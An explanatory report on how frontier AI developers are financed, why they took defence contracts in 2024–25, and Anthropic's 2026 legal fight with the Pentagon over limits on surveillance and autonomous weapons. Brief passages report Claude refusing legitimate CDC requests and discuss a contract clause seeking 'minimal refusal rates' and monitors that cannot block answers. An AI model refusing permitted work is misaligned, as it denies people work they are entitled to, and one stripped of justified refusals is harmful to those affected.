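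The first full-scale American nuclear power station came out of the navy's reactor programme. Hyman Rickover, who ran it, had overseen a compact pressurised-water reactor for the submarine *Nautilus*. His team was working on a larger one for an aircraft carrier when the government cancelled the project in 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission then assigned him to build a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, using the same technology. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh electricity company, provided the site, paid for the turbine plant and put $5 million towards the reactor. The government paid for the rest of the reactor and owned it. Shippingport began supplying electricity in December 1957. Part of its first load of fuel was weapons-grade uranium. Pressurised-water reactors are now the most common type in the world.

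Companies were also reluctant to build reactors without insurance against a serious accident. Private insurers together offered $60 million of cover, but a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. That year, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. The cap was 8% of the study's worst case, so the public would have borne most of the cost of such an accident. After a 1975 reform, reactor owners gradually took over the government's share through a common fund.

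### Who pays Anthropic

AI developers have mostly raised money from investors and sold to civilian customers first. Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Most of this revenue came from businesses that pay by the amount of text or code the models process. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), citing an amended filing, reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

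*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, provided about a quarter of that revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). Government contracts provided less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a version of its prospectus seen by Reuters and cited in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

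OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed source put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion. OpenAI declined to comment.

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $19 billion. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for computing. That is about 25 times its revenue over the past year. Some of the contracts can end early, while others require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

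Anthropic needs more money than its customers have paid so far, and investors and lenders provide the rest. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Lenders finance chips that Anthropic rents. In one deal, called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy the chips, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains.

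Some of this money returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and Anthropic has promised to pay each of them more than $110 billion for computing. Investment totals are therefore a poor measure of outside demand for AI. Revenue is better evidence, though nearly half of it passes through the same cloud companies.

The public share sale raised more than twice the whole Manhattan Project's cost in today's prices. But the project was a greater burden on the economy of its time. A programme that took 0.4% of American GDP today would cost more than $120 billion a year, several times what Anthropic currently spends on computing.

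### A $200 million contract

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, or up to $100 million a year if spread evenly. The contract's share of Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on which year is used. For the latest period, the table uses the $35 billion revenue figure from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $100 million as a share | Full $200 million as a share |
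|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | 26% | 52% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 12 months to September 2026 | About $35 billion | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Anthropic won its Pentagon contract in 2025. The Pentagon could have looked like one of its most important customers when the contract was compared with the company's 2024 sales. Sales then grew so fast that the contract became almost irrelevant to the company's finances.

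The contract's ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. If the prospectus's figure of less than 1% refers to 2025, all government agencies together paid Anthropic less than $46 million that year. Both numbers may exclude government use of Claude through Palantir or a cloud company, which Anthropic may record as commercial sales. The ratio is also a poor measure of military importance, because a contract worth 0.3% of a developer's revenue can still supply a model that officers use in a war, as they did with Claude in Maven.

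The Pentagon plans to spend much more on AI in a broader sense. For fiscal year 2027, it requested $54.6 billion for a group that develops and tests autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That amount would exceed Anthropic's revenue over the past year. But Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request is in the base budget, so nearly all of the increase depends on Congress approving additional money. The funds are for drones and the software that coordinates them, and most need not go to companies that make general models.

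Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes another request, of $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a programme that had no funding in the previous two years. All of that money would also come from a separate budget bill. Even if Congress approved the full amount, it would be less than half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing between July and September 2026.

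### Ending a budget and closing an industry

A government that pays for a weapon can stop making it by cutting off the money. The United States owned the plants that made its weapons material, and it stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s. When South Africa's government scrapped its six bombs, there were no civilian customers to object. But Hanford's last plutonium reactor also supplied steam for generating electricity, and the region lost that power when the reactor shut down in 1987.

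Ending the military budget for a frontier model has much less effect, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 is close to a test of this. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Courts have since given conflicting rulings on related Pentagon measures (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing most of its federal business did not stop it from developing or selling models.

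Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments also push it to keep improving its models. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, more than two and a half times its revenue over the past year. To pay that, it has to sell more to businesses, because it can't expect to raise the money from defence contracts. Many businesses want help with software, so skills that are useful in cyber operations can improve without the military asking for them.

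A government that wanted to stop this would have to close or tightly restrict a commercial industry, causing losses for its customers, lenders and shareholders. The risk of a disaster deterred investors in the early years of nuclear power, but it has not kept them away from AI. Nolan quotes Anthropic's prospectus as warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic was already selling its models when it disclosed this gap, and investors still bought the shares. In the 1950s, a similar gap in insurance delayed private reactors until Congress intervened.

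### What governments still control

The contrast is weaker earlier in the history of AI. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate firing tables for artillery. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. Missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, which helped make chips cheap enough for civilian products. AI also began with public and military money, but companies took over the spending before anyone built a frontier model.

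When governments were paying for AI research, they could slow it by cutting budgets. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for Britain's science funding body, which then cut support for most university work on AI. American defence funding also became harder to get in the 1970s. Researchers call this period an "AI winter". Budget cuts could still damage university research, but they would now have much less effect on the leading developers.

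Governments have other ways of influencing those developers. They approve many of the power lines and generating plants that data centres need. They can also pressure a company by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic would lose little directly from such a refusal, but its prospectus warns that official attitudes could also put off commercial customers.

Export controls take effect faster than budget cuts. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order quickly took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected such confrontations to recur and warned of a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model if an order could cost it billions in revenue. But the order was short-lived and left Anthropic's other models running.

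In an emergency, the US president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies put government orders first. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report large training runs. Taking over a company would be more drastic. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the US Constitution lets the government seize private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation".

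Buying all of Anthropic at its market value at the end of its first day of trading would cost about $1.3 trillion. The Pentagon's entire budget request for 2027 was $1.45 trillion, according to the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Taking control might cost much less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and another class that elects most of the board. Neither gives its owner any right to profits, so a government could argue that they are worth little. Either way, the new owner would still have to decide whether to keep selling Claude.

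Public money also plays a larger part outside the United States. In 2024, China set up a third state-backed fund for its chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Funding varies among China's AI developers, and DeepSeek's came from a hedge fund. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investor MGX has put money into OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. The Gulf funds can sell their shares, but that would not shut down the companies. Like private shareholders, these funds also profit from civilian sales.

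The US government has a large AI programme of its own, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and national laboratories in a single platform for AI-assisted research, and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The department is a successor to the Atomic Energy Commission and still runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. But in December 2025 it signed up 24 organisations to work on the mission, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three companies that were already selling AI models.

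## Why did AI companies turn to defence customers in 2024 and 2025?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had written rules against some or all military uses of their AI. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies. No law had required the old rules, so the companies were free to change them. Outsiders also knew little about how the rules worked in practice. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published lists of prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

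### What the companies stopped forbidding

| Date | Company | Forbidden before | Allowed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Weapons development, and "military and warfare" in general | Military projects that don't involve making or using weapons or harming people or property |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Foreign intelligence analysis | The same analysis, for selected government agencies |
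| November 2024 | Meta | Military, warfare and espionage uses | National security uses by US agencies and their contractors |
| February 2025 | Google | Weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms | No use ruled out by name, but projects need human oversight and respect for international law |

OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses on 10 January 2024 without announcing it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. A more specific reason was that OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it told Verdict that it was unclear whether the old ban allowed this. The Washington Times (2024) also reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that its defence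 work could proceed.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons company, on defences against drones. Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025) reports that the companies described this as AI for "national security missions". OpenAI's rules still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or destroy property, and shooting down a drone destroys property. OpenAI said the partnership complied because it did not involve systems designed to harm people.

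Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions into government contracts. *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives examples of the intelligence work the company would now allow, such as identifying sabotage campaigns and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy. The company still banned the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. In November 2024, an agreement with Palantir and Amazon brought Claude onto classified networks. According to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, the exceptions did not cover weapons or domestic surveillance.

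Meta also made an exception to its ban on military use but kept the ban for everyone else. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that US national security agencies could use Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, and named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Meta's 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibits military, warfare and espionage uses.

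Google went further than Meta by removing its entire list of forbidden applications. It had adopted the list in 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven.

The Pentagon awards followed in the summer of 2025. OpenAI announced its award in June, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) named all four companies on 14 July. The awards paid for prototypes, mainly of AI agents, for warfighting, intelligence and office work. They did not in themselves change any company's usage policy.

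OpenAI and the Pentagon described their contract differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote about health care for service members, data on purchasing, and cyber defence, and said that all uses had to follow its policies. The Pentagon referred to "warfighting and enterprise domains" in its notice, which the contracts database HigherGov reproduced. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader of OpenAI's announcement could easily have missed that the contract covered warfighting.

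### What the contracts asked for

More detail came out on 8 September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the four companies had agreed to much more than selling software.

The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on their models and how they expected AI to develop, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and take part in simulated crises. Google would also report on how America's adversaries were using AI. According to the contracts, this exchange should help refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

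Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such language casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. The wording shows that the companies agreed to work close to those limits. But an autonomous system can be a supply drone or a program that sorts invoices, so the phrase alone is poor evidence that anyone was building autonomous weapons.

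The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their future models. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, objected that this lets them judge the dangers of their own products. The companies have a clear conflict of interest, but an independent assessor would have to get some information about unreleased models from them.

An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for the company's engineers to work inside the military, including at commands in a theatre of war. OpenAI was moving onto classified networks at the time. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Pentagon had not yet released the other companies' equivalent documents, so outsiders could not tell whether their terms were looser.

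The most disputed clause asks OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found it in an updated contract from early 2026. OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

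Accounts of the signature differ, but OpenAI has confirmed that the Pentagon proposed the clause. An ordinary reason to want it is that a public chatbot that declines questions about explosives may also decline to summarise a report on a damaged ammunition store. Anthropic had already made Claude Gov refuse less often. But a low refusal rate does not distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones, so a model trained to refuse less often could stop making both kinds.

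### Money, China and politics

Military contracts made up a tiny part of these companies' income. HigherGov's database lists about $2 million, or 1%, of OpenAI's $200 million award as committed by March 2026, though it may not capture classified work. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a nominal $1. Anthropic's offer also covered Congress and the courts, according to *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*.

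A company that charges $1 may well be hoping for revenue in later years. Fortune (2024) described most of the military's generative AI work as small projects and tests, but said the relationship could become huge. Expected income is therefore a reasonable explanation for the turn to defence customers, though it is hard to test because the companies have not published what they expected.

Nearly all the companies cited rivalry with China in their public reasoning. Clegg wrote that American open models should succeed over Chinese ones. Meta also had a more immediate problem, because Reuters reported on 1 November 2024, three days before his announcement, that Chinese researchers had built a military system on Llama 2. Meta called this use "unauthorized" and the model outdated, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. The report may have affected the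 timing of the announcement, but Meta is very unlikely to have recruited 14 partners in three days.

Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, suggests that Meta had a political motive. Some American politicians wanted to restrict downloadable models because America's rivals could use them. Meta could answer that the US military used them too.

Washington had discussed the Chinese threat for years, so the threat explains why AI companies turned to defence better than it explains why they did so in 2024 and 2025. The timing fits more closely in Google's case. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones, on 20 January 2025, and Google dropped its pledge about two weeks later. But President Trump also took office on 20 January, so the timing fits a wish for political favour equally well.

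Access to Trump can't explain the earlier changes, because OpenAI and Anthropic changed their terms while Joe Biden was president, and Meta did so the day before the 2024 election. It is unclear whether access explains the award to xAI. Its owner, Elon Musk, had spent months working in the White House, but *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that he and Trump had since fallen out publicly and that Trump had threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies.

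Officials seem to have shown interest at first and made demands only later. In November 2023, the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said most available systems were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Biden told national security agencies to adopt frontier models faster in October 2024, after OpenAI and Anthropic had turned to defence customers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the Pentagon was asking to use ChatGPT for "all lawful uses" by early 2026. This pressure helps explain why companies loosened their terms further, but it came too late to explain why they started.

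The remaining explanation is conviction. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that democracies must keep their technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse, and Google gave a similar reason for its new principles. Such statements are weak evidence of conviction when they coincide with a sale. Anthropic has stronger evidence, since it says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure is right, the decision cost more than the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. But blocking Chinese customers also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its models, and Anthropic has accepted investment from Qatar, which is not a democracy.

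The best-documented cause of OpenAI's turn to defence customers is a defence project that its own rules appeared to forbid. Future sales and competition with China gave all the companies reasons to follow, and by 2025 a company that stayed out would have left defence customers to its rivals. The evidence does not allow a more precise ranking of these causes.

### Employees' objections

In May 2024, nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Google replied that its work complied with its AI principles. In February 2025, it removed the weapons pledge from those principles.

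Some OpenAI employees objected to the Anduril partnership on internal forums that December, doubting that the technology would stay limited to defence against drones. Managers replied that the work was restricted to defensive systems. Staff opinion still mattered to the company more than a year later. Albergotti reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether employees would accept ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform before agreeing to offer it there.

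In April 2026, hundreds of Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified work because its secrecy meant harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. The same week, Google was one of eight companies in a new Pentagon agreement covering classified networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Google did not respond to the newspaper. OpenAI, also among the eight, said it wanted "the people defending the United States to have the best tools".

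### Mistral and Helsing

Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known developer of general models, also took on defence work. In February 2025, the month Google dropped its pledge, it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company that makes attack drones. The two companies planned to develop models that combine images, language and actions, so that a military machine could interpret its surroundings and communicate with its operator. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its services access to Mistral's models.

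Mistral had less to reverse, because it had released its first model in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no restrictions on military use. Its reasons were also partly different, because European governments were worried about Russia and about depending on American suppliers. Mistral is only one European company, but its choices suggest that American politics was not essential to the turn to defence customers.

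### From civilian product to military supply

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet to the public in March 2024. By 26 June, less than four months later, it was available in Amazon's online marketplace for American intelligence agencies. For comparison, Rickover's team took about four years to turn a naval reactor project into the Shippingport power station.

The work of connecting Claude to classified systems showed that getting a model into an agency's catalogue is much easier than making it useful in a war. Even so, the Pentagon called its method "commercial-first", meaning it would start from products companies already sold. The July 2025 awards paid for prototypes built on existing models, including some that Anthropic planned to fine-tune on defence data.

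Meta had even less to do, because other companies adapted Llama for the armed forces. Oracle used it to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI, an American data company, was fine-tuning it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. The Chinese researchers had adapted Llama 2 in the same way, without Meta's permission.

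## Can a developer sell a model and refuse some military uses?

Meta could not stop Chinese military researchers from adapting Llama 2, because they already had the weights. Anthropic seemed better placed to keep some uses off limits in 2025, because it was selling to the US government under a signed contract. After it refused to allow two uses of Claude, the Pentagon tried to cut it off from the whole defence industry, and by March 2026 Anthropic was suing the Pentagon.

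### Two refusals and "any lawful use"

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute over these limits began in autumn 2025, when they were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

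Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, for example, and a model could turn millions of such records into profiles of individuals. Better models might remove the objection to autonomous weapons but would make the surveillance problem worse.

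A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either use, so the argument was mostly about who would decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is right, this was a serious objection, because an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to answer the phone. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

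Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### The orders of 27 February

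Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

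Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it, such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred Amazon, which serves the Pentagon, from continuing to rent computers to Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to order such a ban.

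In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March, in a federal court in California and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
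|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the other designation, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | California | Permanently struck down the first designation and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

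On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

The final rulings differed partly because the courts applied different laws. The law before the California court, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin held that the law refers to covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms.

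In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains. As RedState explains, that law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so as to disrupt its function, and does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something. He added that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

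The wording of the laws only partly explains why the courts ruled differently. Anthropic also argued in both courts that the government had punished it for its public statements. Lin agreed, noting that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and that officials mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim.

The courts also drew different conclusions from similar technical facts. Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once it is running on a classified network, and the government dropped its claim to the contrary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin gave more weight to the Pentagon's ability to test every new version before using it.

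The D.C. Circuit had a reasonable technical concern, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the concern applies to every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the decision could let officials use the 2018 law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

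Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, complaining that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed pro-government rulings, which is a small sample.

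Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development and battlefield management. That doesn't match the court record, in which only autonomous warfare and mass surveillance remained in dispute. He may have been thinking of defence contractors that buy Claude on ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter.

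Civilian agencies, by contrast, have adopted Claude. On 27 October, Anthropic announced a 40% discount on the model for federal, state and local government, according to Business Today. The company says about 500 government organisations now use it.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its 1 May agreement on classified networks but included Google, OpenAI and xAI. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so the companies replacing Anthropic presumably accepted it in some form, but most of the contract texts are not public.

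The change took longer than the six months Trump had allowed, which ended on 27 August. On 10 September, about a tenth of the classified work still had to move, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month, Vincent reported. American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which had begun the day after Trump's order.

The seven months show how much power Anthropic gained by refusing. The company could cause the Pentagon considerable trouble while no other frontier model was ready for classified work, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using AI for either purpose, because other suppliers were willing to take over.

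### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the orders against Anthropic, and it claims to have kept similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's July statement that its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions".

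The Pentagon seemed to grant OpenAI the limits it had just punished Anthropic for requesting. The contract wording that OpenAI published around the time of the deal may explain why. It allowed all lawful purposes and ruled out directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed the use. Under OpenAI's wording, a later change in Pentagon policy could weaken the limit on weapons without breaching the contract.

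Amodei attacked the deal in a message to his staff, which The Information published in March. He called its technical protections "safety theater" and some of the public statements about it "straight up lies". He wrote this about a competitor on the day he lost a customer, and later apologised for the tone. Other critics objected that surveillance can be extensive and still lawful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had rushed, and OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Some users had already deleted ChatGPT in protest, according to Harris and Cho.

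OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. The cloud-only restriction could be more useful than the wording on weapons, because a drone that loses its connection can't use a model in a data centre. But it would not stop a cloud-based model from choosing targets in advance.

### Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

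Google's withdrawal from Project Maven was simpler, because the company stopped doing the work altogether and did not have to monitor anyone's use of its technology afterwards. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project. In June 2018, managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, but the project went ahead without the company.

Microsoft refused one military use of its services but continued to serve the customer. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found support for parts of the report. In September, it switched off some storage and AI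 services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry but kept its other contracts.

Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its own computers. It had said in May that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. But it acted only after journalists had identified the unit's use of the services, and The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article.

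### Licences and Chinese military use

A developer that publishes its model's weights has to rely on the licence to prevent military use. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited such use, but researchers from institutions including the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, used a 13-billion-weight version to build a tool called ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that they had fine-tuned it to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for a language model. The researchers' paper does not show that the army used the tool in the field. Meta could object, but it had no realistic way to sue a Chinese military institute or delete the institute's copy.

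DeepSeek's licences suggest that the wording makes little difference to whether a military tries to use a model. The licence for its original V3 model prohibited military use "in any way", whereas R1 came out in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction. Reuters found in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices that year mentioned DeepSeek. It also reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco said one of its military vehicles ran on DeepSeek's technology. Procurement notices and company announcements are better evidence of what the military wants than of what works, but these give no sign that a licence has stopped anyone from trying to use the models.

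Licences can have more effect in the developer's own country than abroad. An American defence contractor had good reason to wait for Meta's permission before using Llama, because a court could seize its assets and breaking the licence could harm its reputation.

### What each kind of refusal can enforce

| Means | While the model runs on the supplier's servers | Once it runs on the customer's network |
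|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier can look for violations and end the service | The supplier can sue, but may never learn of a violation |
| Trained refusal | Filters and monitoring can reinforce it | It still works, unless the customer gets around it or removes it by fine-tuning |
| Cloud access | The supplier can cut off an account quickly | The supplier can only withhold new versions |
| Licence on published weights | Rarely relevant, since users have their own copies | The supplier can sue, but can't recall the copies |

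Claude's two limits were purely contractual. The military version includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block an answer. If an agency had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

Training Claude to enforce the limits itself would be difficult. An analyst who asks it to match phone numbers with addresses may be looking for a foreign spy or compiling a file on protesters, and the wording could be the same. Claude can also refuse legitimate requests, as its ordinary commercial version did in 2025 with some from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, trained refusals also carry a legal risk for the supplier.

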